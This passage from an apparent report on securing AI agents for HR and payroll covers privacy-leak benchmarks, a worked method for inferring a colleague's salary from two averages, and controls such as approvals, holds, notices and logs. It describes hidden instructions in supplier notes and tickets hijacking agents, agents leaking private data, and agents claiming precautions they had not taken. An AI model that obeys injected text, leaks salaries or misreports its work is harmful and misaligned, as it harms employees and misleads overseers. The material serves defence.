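| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
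| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate but left out almost half of what the recipients needed. In general, agents that passed on more of the needed items also leaked more, but the correlation was moderate (0.40), which leaves room for models that leak less and still pass on what recipients need. Grok-3 leaked more than twice as much as GPT-5 while passing on barely more of the needed items.

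GPT-5 also leaked more when Fu and colleagues told it to be thorough and concrete. When the user also listed material to draw on, the violation rate nearly doubled, and the agent passed on slightly less of what the recipient needed. But in their published example of such a request, the user tells the agent to mention a possible delay to the recipient's promotion and an HR case about him. An agent that complies discloses something improper, but doing so on instruction is a different failure from adding the HR case unasked.

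Warnings helped GPT-5 a little. An instruction to withhold sensitive information cut its violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also cut the share of needed items it passed on from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking it to consider the sender's and recipient's roles first gave a slightly better trade-off, with a violation rate of 22.1% and 84.9% of needed items passed on.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested in CI-Work. AgentCIScope, from October 2026, tests some of the replacements on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Salary and compensation details are among its 39 types of protected information. It tests twelve agents, each combining a model with a framework, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. The table shows six of them.

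| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

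These rates describe hard cases, so they don't mean that agents have got worse since CI-Work. Guo and colleagues wrote requests that tempt an agent to include too much, then kept only the tasks on which a test agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked something. Rates in everyday use are probably much lower. The agents also didn't receive the privacy rules that the researchers used to judge them.

Opus 5 in Claude Code completed nearly as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Flash but leaked on about a third as many, so an agent doesn't have to leak to be useful. The same model leaked more in one framework than in another, so a company should test the product it plans to buy rather than rely on results for the model inside it. A company that runs the same pay report every month should also repeat the test several times, because all twelve agents leaked on more tasks over five runs than in one.

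The agents were better at protecting data that is obviously secret. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences. A salary is easy to recognise in a payroll table, but may be easier to miss in a manager's note such as "Helen is on 74 after the spring review".

An agent can also reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) gave personal assistants private facts about a user, such as an illness or money trouble, and had them answer routine messages about travel and meals. Another model then read each reply and guessed the secret. A case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the secret away. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the secret, yet the guesser found it within three guesses 25.2 percentage points more often than it did from replies written without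 the secret. For Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, the difference was about 16 points. An HR agent might similarly refuse to tell Owen what Helen earns, then explain that a rise to $72,000 would still leave him below her.

An agent that serves several employees can carry information between them. If HR discusses Helen's salary with it on Monday and it saves the figure in shared memory, the figure may appear in an answer to Owen on Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested such systems on 265 workplace scenarios. Giving each user a separate agent with only that user's data significantly reduced violations, largely because the agents shared less information of any kind, but they also did their work less well. Adding memory made agents better at leaving out facts that a task didn't need, but it also let more information reach people who shouldn't have had it.

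### What averages give away

Averages can reveal one person's salary even though they don't name anyone. Suppose Owen asks for the average salary of the five purchasing analysts and gets $62,000. He then asks for the average of the four who joined before Helen and gets $59,000. The five earn 5 × $62,000 = $310,000 in total, and the four earn 4 × $59,000 = $236,000, so Helen earns the difference, $74,000.

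This is called the differencing problem. If *A* is the average for *n* people and *B* is the average after removing one of them, the missing person's salary is

*nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*

Owen could also work out Helen's salary without defining the smaller group himself, by asking for the team's average pay in the month before she leaves and again in the month after. This works if nobody else's pay has changed.

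Rounding the averages gives only limited protection. If the agent rounds both to the nearest $1,000, each could be off by up to $500, so Owen's estimate of Helen's salary could be off by up to 5 × $500 + 4 × $500 = $4,500. He would still know that she earns between $69,500 and $78,500.

The usual protection is a minimum group size. If the HR system refuses to give an average for fewer than five people, Owen can't get the second figure. But he can use larger groups. Suppose the 12 people in Cole's team average $65,750 and the 11 other than Helen average $65,000. Both groups are well above the minimum, and Helen's salary is again 12 × 65,750 − 11 × 65,000 = $74,000. To prevent this, the system would also have to compare each request with earlier ones and refuse if the two groups differ by only a few people.

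A limit on the number of questions doesn't stop this attack either, because Owen needs only two. A limit of one would stop him if he acted alone, but he could get a colleague to ask the other question. The system must therefore compare requests from everybody, so it will sometimes block an innocent person because of what somebody else asked earlier.

No check on requests can account for what Owen learns elsewhere. If he and the other three analysts tell one another their salaries, he can work out Helen's from the five-person average.

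Another approach is to add a random error to each answer. If the error in each average is typically about $1,500, the averages are still useful, but the typical error in Owen's result is 1,500 × √(5² + 4²), or about $9,600. The system has to give the same answer whenever the group and the salaries are the same, or Owen could ask each question 100 times and average away most of the error. Differential privacy is a formal version of this idea that limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the privacy losses from separate answers add up, and that tracking the total over an agent's whole session is still an open problem.

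For most companies, a simpler solution is to have HR calculate averages for a fixed set of groups once a year and let the agent quote only those. Owen then can't invent a group that leaves Helen out. If only one person has joined or left a group, he could still estimate that person's salary by comparing this year's table with last year's, so HR should check for that before publishing.

### Why the agent can't refuse every question about pay

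An agent that refused every question about pay would leak very little, but it would also withhold information that employees may have a legal right to see. The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, lets workers ask how their pay is set and what colleagues doing the same or equivalent work earn on average. It also bars employers from asking applicants about previous salaries, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026), so a recruiting agent must not ask either. Human Resources Online's *The EU Pay Transparency Directive* adds that employers must publish salary ranges in job advertisements and report on gender pay gaps.

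EU countries had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most were late. Euractiv reported on 18 September that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so fully. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted part of it, 13 countries were working on drafts, and Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg had published no legislation. By then, the European Commission had not begun formal proceedings over the delay. A directive generally binds private employers only through national law, so a company with staff in several countries needs different answers for each and has to keep them up to date.

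The directive makes the differencing problem more pressing because it requires separate averages for women and men. If Helen is the only woman among the five analysts, the women's average is her salary. In such cases, the directive lets countries restrict the figure to workers' representatives, labour inspectors or the national equality body. Where a country has done so, the agent should tell Owen whom to contact, because a plain refusal would leave him thinking he has no right to a comparison.

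In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects the right of most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, to discuss their pay with one another. The act doesn't require a company to tell one employee what another earns. But an agent that tells an employee "salaries are confidential and staff must not discuss them" is stating a rule that US employers generally may not impose on the employees the act covers.

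When Owen asks what Helen earns, a good agent would therefore decline to tell him. It would show him his own pay and the range for his job, and explain how to request the average if the law where he works entitles him to it. It would also leave him free to ask Helen.

### Fields, masks and read logs

The HR system can enforce much of this before the model receives any data. Field-level permissions let it control separately whose records a requester may open and which fields of each record it returns. The table shows possible rules for Helen's record.

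| Field | Helen | David Cole | Owen | Agent that sorts help-desk tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | shown | shown | shown | shown |
| Salary | shown | shown during the pay review | hidden | hidden |
| Bank account | last four digits | hidden | hidden | hidden |

Showing only the last four digits of a bank account number is an example of masking, which replaces a value with a less revealing one. Helen can check which account receives her pay, but someone who has hijacked her session can't copy the full number. A salary can be masked as a pay band, though a narrow band still reveals roughly what someone earns.

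As with other access rules, the HR system itself has to hide or mask salary data. Then a model that opens a record too early, as many did in DeputyBench, still won't receive the salary.

The rule for Cole depends on his purpose. Lahjouji and Colaco describe data warehouses that tie each access to a declared purpose and generate views that mask data according to that purpose. The agent shouldn't declare the purpose, since Cole could falsely tell it that he is doing a pay review. It is safer for the HR system to open the salary field to managers when HR starts the review and close it when the review ends.

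Field-level permissions protect only the HR system's own records. They don't cover salaries that somebody has exported to a spreadsheet or an offer letter attached to an email. The company should therefore look for such copies before it switches an agent on, and keep payroll exports out of the folders its agents search.

Permissions also don't control what an agent does with data it was allowed to read. During the review, Cole's agent could read Helen's salary and then include it in an email to Owen. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a check for this. After the agent reads something, a second model lists the facts in it, whom they concern and who is due to receive them. Before the agent sends a message, the check lets each fact through, replaces it with something more general or blocks it. In a salary case in *AgentSocialBench* (2026), for instance, an HR agent may tell a hiring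 panel that candidates' expectations are "within the posted range" but may not pass one candidate's figures to another.

Wang and Zhang ran five models on 389 tasks and tried three questions that the checker could ask about each fact.

| Protection | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| A general instruction to protect privacy | 43.0% |
| Checker asks whether the fact identifies someone else | 26.5% |
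| Checker asks whether the task needs the fact | 19.7% |
| Checker asks whether the fact suits this recipient and purpose | 17.8% |

The last question, which comes from contextual integrity, worked best, though only slightly better than asking whether the task needs the fact. Helpfulness barely fell, from 2.60 to 2.59 on a three-point scale. But the agents still leaked on more than one task in six, so the checker can't replace hiding fields. For salaries, a company can add a simpler test, in which ordinary software searches each outgoing message for any salary the agent has read in that session and holds the message if the HR system wouldn't show that field to the recipient. It would catch "$74,000" and could be set to catch "74k", but it would miss "slightly more than you".

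Changing an employee's bank account alters their record, but reading their salary leaves no trace unless the system logs it. A useful log entry identifies the requester, the agent, the record, the fields and the purpose. For an average salary, the entry also needs to list everyone in the group. Otherwise, nobody can tell when two requests differed by only one person, whose salary can be calculated from the two averages. The log should leave out the salaries themselves so that stealing the log doesn't expose them.

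## Approvals, waiting periods, notices and logs

Suppose a thief hijacks Helen Marsh's login session and tells the company's agent to send her pay to a new bank account. The company can still prevent the theft if somebody else has to approve the change, if the change takes effect only after a delay, or if Helen hears about it in time. Otherwise, how soon the company finds out and how much it can undo depend on its logs.

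### Who should approve a change

Separation of duties means requiring one person to request a sensitive action and a different person to approve it. An agent that asks the requester "Send all your pay to the account ending in 4417?" doesn't provide this. The question catches mistakes, such as a mistyped account number, but a thief will say yes, as Costello did when posing as a ServiceNow administrator. Asking for a fresh login with MFA helps against a thief who has only a copied session, but not against one who has already registered their own phone on Helen's account.

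Someone in payroll would be a suitable approver for Helen's bank change, and would log in to the HR system separately to approve it there. The approver also needs information that the thief doesn't control. David Cole's review would add little, because he doesn't know where Helen banks. A second AI agent reading the same conversation would have the same problem.

Payroll can get this information by calling Helen on a number the company had before the request. Washington State tells its payroll offices to call the employee before entering bank details that arrive by email, and not to reply to the email. The University of South Dakota's *Changing Direct Deposit* requires personal contact with HR or payroll in case a thief controls the employee's email. In a case from the Maryland Attorney General's *Consumer Alert*, a payroll manager asked an employee to confirm a change and learned that she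 hadn't requested it.

Washington also suggests asking the employee an easy question, such as what year they started. A thief inside Helen's Workday account can probably look up the answer. The call protects her mainly because it reaches her own phone, and she can say she never asked for the change without having to prove anything. If she doesn't answer, payroll should hold the change and keep paying the old account.

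### What the approver has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

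The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
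| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Rearranging made no difference when a violation depended on several linked steps; volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fuller screens. Bad requests are much rarer in a payroll office than in this test, so payroll staff may be less alert to them.

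The approval prompt for Helen's change should tell the approver that from Friday all her pay will go to an account added ten minutes ago, and that somebody registered a new phone on her login this morning. "Run `update_payment_elections` for H. Marsh?" would be a poor prompt because it omits both facts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from the action. Payroll can easily undo a bank change until it locks the pay run, so the prompt should also give that deadline.

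An approval should cover only the exact change the approver saw. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe one method, in which software prepares the complete action, a person approves a digital fingerprint of it, and the software checks that the action still matches the fingerprint before carrying it out. If a thief swaps the account number after payroll approves the request, the fingerprints won't match and the change will fail.

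### Approval by habit

People who approve many requests may stop reading them. The best evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding product. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so this figure proves little by itself. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

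*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over the study's seven months, which would justify more approvals. However, reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which fits habit better than a considered change of opinion.

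Some people turn approvals off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

Software can be more dependable than a tired approver. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers stopped only six that it missed. Together they would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to promote the automated check, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In payroll diversion, software may be unable to detect anything wrong with the request itself, since Helen could have typed the same words, but a payroll approver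 can phone her to check.

Approvals should be rare and require more than a click. If 5,000 employees each change banks once every ten years, payroll gets 500 requests a year, or about two per working day, and has time to call each employee to confirm. If the agent also needs payroll's approval for every address change and payslip request, staff are more likely to approve a bank change without checking it. The system could refuse an approval until the approver has recorded the number called and the result. Payroll could also insert an occasional fake request to test whether staff catch it.

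### A bank change two days before payday

A waiting period, or hold, is a delay between entering a change and its taking effect. Without one, a change affects the next pay cheque if it is entered before payroll locks the payment details. In HiBob's *Bank Account Changes and Payroll Processing Deadlines* (2026), the lock is at 3:30 p.m. Pacific time two business days before payday. A company that uses this deadline and pays every second Friday would lock the details on the Wednesday afternoon before payday.

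| Change entered on Wednesday | This Friday's pay | First pay sent to the new account | Time to object before the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m., no hold | new account | this Friday | 5½ hours |
| 4 p.m., no hold | old account | two weeks after this Friday | almost 14 days |
| 10 a.m., seven-day hold | old account | two weeks after this Friday | just over 14 days |

Without a hold, a thief can time the change so that Helen has only minutes to object. A seven-day hold gives her at least seven days, whenever the thief makes the change. Locking payroll earlier doesn't guarantee her that time. Winona State University's *Changing Bank Account* describes student payroll that locks eight days before payday, so a change made two days before payday can't affect that payment. But a thief who knows the schedule can enter the change just before the lock.

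The hold can delay an honest employee's wages if her old account is closed. If Helen closed hers on Monday and asked for the change on Wednesday morning, Friday's pay will still go to the closed account. According to Ohio State University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the bank usually returns such money within two to four business days, and payroll then reissues it. Truman State University reissues payments on Thursdays, after checking that the money has come back. On Truman State's schedule, Helen would get her wages at least six days late, or 13 days late if the money missed the first Thursday, and she could easily miss a rent payment.

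Suppose the hold affects 25 people a year in this position, and each case costs the company $100 in staff time and an emergency payment. The total is $2,500, which is less than one diverted pay cheque of $3,000 but excludes the trouble to employees. Companies can reduce that trouble by telling employees to keep the old account open until the first deposit reaches the new one, as the North Carolina Office of the State Controller's *Bank Details* advises.

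North Carolina also lets employees ask HR for an earlier start. A company needs some exception of this kind, but the agent shouldn't be able to grant it, because a thief can ask for it too by claiming that the old account is closed. The Washington Office of Financial Management's *Guidance for state agency employers when updating an employee's electronic fund transfer* (2021) has a useful rule for this. If an employee changed banks without telling payroll in time, the employer doesn't reissue the pay until the money has come back. When a thief falsely claims that Helen's account is closed, the payment still reaches her, because the bank returns it only if the account really is closed.

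Payroll can also pay by paper cheque in the meantime. Washington tests a new account for five business days and posts a cheque if payday comes first. In its example, a change verified on 11 February was in time for direct deposit on the 25 February payday, but one verified on 17 February wasn't. Spalding University's *Changes to Direct Deposit Information* also allows payroll to issue the next pay by cheque while it verifies the new details. But a thief who got into Helen's account may have changed her home address as well, so the cheque should go to the address the company had before, or Helen should collect it and show identification.

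By contrast, the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced that it was replacing a 30-day hold on online bank changes with processing in one business day (*Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements and Expedites Direct Deposit Changes*, 2025). People who couldn't use its online service would have to prove their identity in person. The agency's acting head said it was losing over $100 million a year to direct deposit fraud, according to NBC Chicago. That figure doesn't show how much thieves took through online changes, so we can't use it to judge whether the hold had failed. Stronger identity proofing is a sensible defence against impostors, but it won't stop a thief who takes over a session after the real person has logged in.

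### Notices that reach the employee

A hold helps Helen only if she learns of the change. If the thief controls her mailbox, an inbox rule like Storm-2657's can delete every warning the company sends there. The FBI's *Cybercriminals Utilize Social Engineering Techniques To Obtain Employee Credentials* had already described this trick in 2018. A message in the agent's chat window won't reach her either, because the thief is reading the chat.

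| Notice sent to | A thief has changed Helen's contact details | Helen has changed them herself |
|---|---|---|
| Her work mailbox | the thief can hide it | reaches Helen |
| Her new phone or address | reaches the thief | reaches Helen |
| Her old phone or address | reaches Helen | may reach nobody, or a stranger |
| Both old and new | reaches Helen and the thief | reaches Helen |

Sending the notice to both is the best choice. It warns the thief that Helen may object, but that does little harm if the hold is already in place. The notice should leave out her salary and full account number in case a stranger now has her old phone number.

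A notice sent to the old phone number won't reach the employee after a SIM swap, so a company needs more than one channel. The FBI advises businesses that detect a fraudulent transfer to alert the user by phone, email and text message. Washington has payroll offices send a letter after a bank change. Letters are slow, so the hold has to allow for the delay. If the post takes four days and the employee is away for another four, a seven-day hold may end before they open the letter.

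Helen should be able to stop the change without logging in, because the thief may have locked her out. Stopping it would only keep her pay going to the old account, so payroll can accept her objection first and verify it later. The notice should not include links, because employees who get used to clicking real ones will be easier to fool with fake ones. It could instead tell Helen to call payroll on the number printed on her payslip.

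### Linking events across systems

A new mailbox rule, a new MFA device and a new bank account are each ordinary, but all three on one employee's accounts within a few days match Storm-2657's method. Microsoft shows logs from one case in which the mailbox rule and the payroll change happened on the same day. The email system logged the rule and Workday logged the payroll change, so someone watching only Workday would have seen what looked like an employee changing banks.

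A hypothetical company of 5,000 people shows why linking the events is useful. On an average working day, its employees create 25 mailbox rules, register ten MFA devices and make two bank changes. The table gives the number of false alarms that would occur if these events were unrelated.

| The company raises an alert for | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Every new mailbox rule | 25 a day |
| Every new MFA device | 10 a day |
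| Every bank change | 2 a day |
| A bank change within five working days after a new rule or a new device | about 17 a year |
| A bank change within five working days after both | one every eight years |

The alert that needs all three events gives almost no false alarms, but it would miss too many thefts. Storm-2755 changed MFA settings on only a few of the accounts it took over. An alert for a bank change plus either of the other events would catch more thieves, and payroll could easily investigate 17 cases a year. The real number would be higher because the events are somewhat related. A new employee, for example, may do all three in the first week. A thief could also wait more than five days, so the company might use a longer window and accept more alarms.

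Logs can sometimes reveal the thief sooner. In Storm-2755's attacks, Microsoft found that the session ID stayed the same while the software using it changed from the victim's browser to Axios, a tool that programs use to make web requests. A system that detects this change could end the session before the thief reaches payroll.

### What the agent's log should record

If an agent uses its own service account to change an employee's bank details in Workday, the log may show only that the agent made the change. An investigator also needs to know who asked for the change and on what basis the agent went ahead.

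| Item | Entry for Helen's bank change |
|---|---|
| Requester | Helen's employee number, her session and the network address it came from |
| Agent | the agent's own identity and the version of its instructions |
| Authority used | Helen's token or the agent's account, and any approval |
| Evidence seen | the result of the MFA check, payroll's record of the call, and the documents the agent read |
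| Action taken | the exact tool call, the old and new accounts in masked form, and the HR system's response |

The systems that make the checks and changes should write the log entries. An agent's own report isn't reliable enough, since agents in the SEA tests said they had taken precautions when they hadn't. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much detail a log needs. Their monitor recorded each tool call, its effects and the sources of each file the agent created. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 48 without the links between files and their sources, and only 16 without a record of the earlier steps. It detected 51 when some records were missing. A log that contains only the final bank change would therefore have limited use.

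A monitor can also use these records to block an action before it happens. In tests on one agent, blocking suspicious actions cut successful violations from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when records were missing and the monitor blocked everything it couldn't assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

### Undoing the change

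Microsoft recommends resetting the victim's password, cancelling open sessions and tokens, removing unfamiliar MFA devices, restoring the bank details and deleting the thief's mailbox rules. The company should normally end the thief's session before payroll restores Helen's bank details, because otherwise the thief can change them again. If payroll is about to lock, though, the company should freeze the bank details first and then deal with the session.

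An agent could help with this, but its tool should only be able to restore the account that was on file before the change. If the tool accepted any account number, a thief could report a fake theft and have the agent "restore" Helen's pay to the thief's own account. The company should also cancel any of the agent's pending tasks from the hijacked session.

After payday, recovering the money depends on the banks. The FBI advises victims to ask for a recall or reversal as soon as they recognise the fraud. Ohio State says its payroll office can reverse an incorrect payment within five business days, although its examples are overpayments. A reversal is unlikely to recover much if the thief has already emptied the account.

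### Who bears the lost wages

In a case before the Maine Supreme Judicial Court, criminals had redirected the pay of eleven hospital employees. The hospital investigated only after two employees reported that their wages hadn't arrived. One of the other victims, a doctor named Dorsey, lost $8,432.98. The hospital told the FBI and its bank, but recovered only $79.65 of her wages, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *Direct deposit problem stemmed from data breach*.

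Dorsey sued and won. According to Justia's summary of the 2022 decision, *Dorsey v. Northern Light Health*, the employer broke Maine's wage laws because it hadn't deposited the wages in her account and so hadn't "paid" her. It was liable even though the criminals had used her own stolen username and password. The same reasoning would probably apply if an agent had made the change. The decision covers only Maine, and courts elsewhere may divide the loss differently, but the risk of paying the same wages twice gives employers a good reason to pay for holds and phone calls.

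### Nacha's 2026 rules for payroll payments

Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, which carries direct deposits in the United States. Since 20 March 2026, Nacha has required employers to put the label "PAYROLL" on wages sent to employees' personal accounts. The label covers bonuses and commissions but not pensions or travel expenses. It can help the receiving bank notice that a new account is collecting several people's wages. A thief who uses a different account for each victim wouldn't create this pattern, and Nacha doesn't require banks to act on the label.

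A second set of rules requires banks and employers to look for fraudulent payments. The rules took effect on 20 March for all sending banks and for the largest employers, payment processors and receiving banks, and on 22 June for the rest. Nacha expects them to have procedures "reasonably intended to identify" suspicious payments and to review those procedures at least once a year. The rules cover account takeover and payments obtained under "false pretenses", including by someone impersonating an employee. Nacha suggests that employers control changes to payroll payment details, which would include changes made through an agent.

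The rules don't require anyone to check every payment, or to check any payment before processing it. An employer could comply by reviewing bank changes after payday, when the thief may already have the money. A receiving bank that suspects fraud may delay access to the money while it investigates, and may return the payment as questionable. The rules also don't change who is liable, so a Maine employer that follows them would still owe its employee the missing wages.

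## Which safeguards organisations use

Official advisers broadly agree on how to secure AI agents, but private companies don't have to follow their advice. The large HR and IT platforms offer many of the recommended safeguards. Some are on by default, while others depend on the customer's administrators. Evidence about which safeguards companies use is much weaker, and comes mostly from published payroll procedures, incident reports and general remarks by officials and security vendors.

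### What the official guidance recommends

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes hijacked goals, misused tools and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. It credits hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Some of the reviewers work for companies that sell agents or protection for them, such as Zenity. These reviewers know the problems well, but their employers benefit when customers buy products to solve them.

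The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the fullest government guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

NIST has published less about agents so far. In February, it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, drew on public comments on that paper to discuss five risky habits in companies' use of agents. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

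All three groups want each agent to have its own identity, narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly. Descope, which sells login software, quotes OWASP's advice to issue tokens "per task" and to use credentials that expire immediately after use. All three also want companies to be able to trace an action to whoever was responsible.

The government agencies give the most detailed advice. They advise companies to keep a registry of approved agents, refuse access to any agent that isn't in it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. They say agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. They also advise checking permissions at every request, because an earlier decision may be out of date. For example, if HR moves an employee out of purchasing at noon, an agent that checked the employee's role that morning shouldn't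 grant them purchasing access that afternoon.

This is sensible advice, but the agencies support it with invented scenarios and don't measure how much each practice helps. They list dozens of practices without ranking them by cost or effect. The list includes fairly easy steps, such as preventing agents from editing logs, and steps that may be beyond a small IT department, such as making each agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code.

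### Should agents do this work at all?

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice after an agent behaved in an unintended way. Taken literally, the advice rules out most of the agents that companies are now buying for HR and IT, since a password reset can give access to many systems and payroll data is sensitive.

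But the same guidance explains how to protect high-impact actions. Agents should get credentials for such an action only when they need them, and a person should approve it first. The guidance also recommends starting with low-risk tasks and widening an agent's access gradually. These recommendations probably reflect an expectation that some organisations will give agents riskier tasks.

A company could apply the strict rule to the changes that would do the most harm. Its agent could explain the holiday policy on its own and prepare a change of bank details for payroll to approve, but have no tool for resetting an administrator's login. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions before using an agent. If employees change their home address through an ordinary form, for instance, an attacker has no agent to persuade to change someone else's.

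OWASP's principle is less strict. Aikido, a security company, describes it as "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle limits how much the agent decides for itself as well as its permissions. If two agents can access bank details, the one that must follow a fixed procedure has less agency than the one that chooses its own steps. Microsoft justifies this distinction in its post on the OWASP list, on the grounds that a system can work as designed and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

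The stated goal of NIST's project is to speed up the adoption of AI agents by showing how existing security standards can reduce the risks. NIST doesn't tell companies to keep agents away from sensitive work.

### How often a person should approve

The advisers differ most on human approval. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from January, recommends "per-action approval" as one way to constrain agents. The government agencies want approval before high-impact actions. They say the people who design or run the system should decide which actions those are, because an agent might wrongly decide that it doesn't need to ask. NIST warns that too many requests cause "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" to keep the work moving.

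A company's approval workload depends heavily on what it asks people to approve. In Helen Marsh's example, the agent needed four tool calls when she joined, two to change her bank details and five when she left. At those rates, a company of 5,000 people with 1,000 joiners, 1,000 leavers and 500 bank changes a year would need 10,000 approvals a year if people approved every tool call, or 2,500 if they approved each request once.

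| What a person approves | Approvals a year | Approvals per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 10,000 | 40 |
| Each request as a whole | 2,500 | 10 |
| Bank changes only | 500 | 2 |

Staff who get forty approval requests a day are likely to start approving them by habit, whereas with two a day they have time to phone each employee. NIST mentions a compromise in which the agent submits a "flight plan" and a person approves the whole plan once. This resembles the second row of the table, but it works only if software stops the agent from departing from the plan.

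The agencies' approach seems best for HR and IT because it requires a proper check for the few changes that are hard to undo, but no approval for reading an employee's leaving date. For actions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest approval by several AI agents. This takes less staff time than approval by people, but a second agent that reads the same false information may well be misled too.

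### Which rules are binding

All of this guidance is voluntary for private companies. OWASP cannot enforce its list, and the agencies describe their guidance as general.

US federal agencies have to apply controls from SP 800-53, NIST's security catalogue. NIST is writing versions of the catalogue, called overlays, for particular kinds of AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project began with a concept paper in August 2025. By 20 October 2026, NIST had released an outline for predictive AI but listed no draft for agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term for all AI.

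For now, employers in the United States are more likely to face binding rules on wages and payments than on agents. Nacha requires them to look for fraudulent payments, and employers in Maine still owe employees their wages if a thief diverts them. These rules apply whether a person or an agent changed the bank details.

### What the platforms switch on

Workday and ServiceNow start agents with fairly safe permissions. By default, ServiceNow limits an agent to the permissions of the person using it. Workday does the same when an employee connects an outside agent. In either product, an administrator can widen the agent's permissions by giving it its own account. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, safety depends partly on whether employees who build agents heed the warning about sharing their own credentials.

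Whether a person must approve an agent's actions depends more on the customer. ServiceNow's service desk agent works without a person only if the customer selects "autopilot", and customers can require supervision for individual tools. However, ServiceNow's defaults allowed the attack in which hidden instructions in a ticket led one agent to recruit another. Workday's administrators must decide whether to extend MFA requirements to tasks done through the agent.

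Elsewhere, agents are moving towards asking users fewer questions. Anthropic, for example, has made an automated check the default in its coding product. If an HR supplier did the same for changes to bank details, it would lose the protection of phoning the employee to confirm them.

Sotiropoulos lists Workday, Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce among the products that combine a registry of agents with audit records and enforcement of company policy. The slides describe this group as proprietary and incomplete, but with valuable features. An audit feature isn't much use if the customer hasn't switched it on or if the records don't show who made the request. A customer can test this by asking the agent to make a harmless change and checking whether the log names both the employee and the agent.

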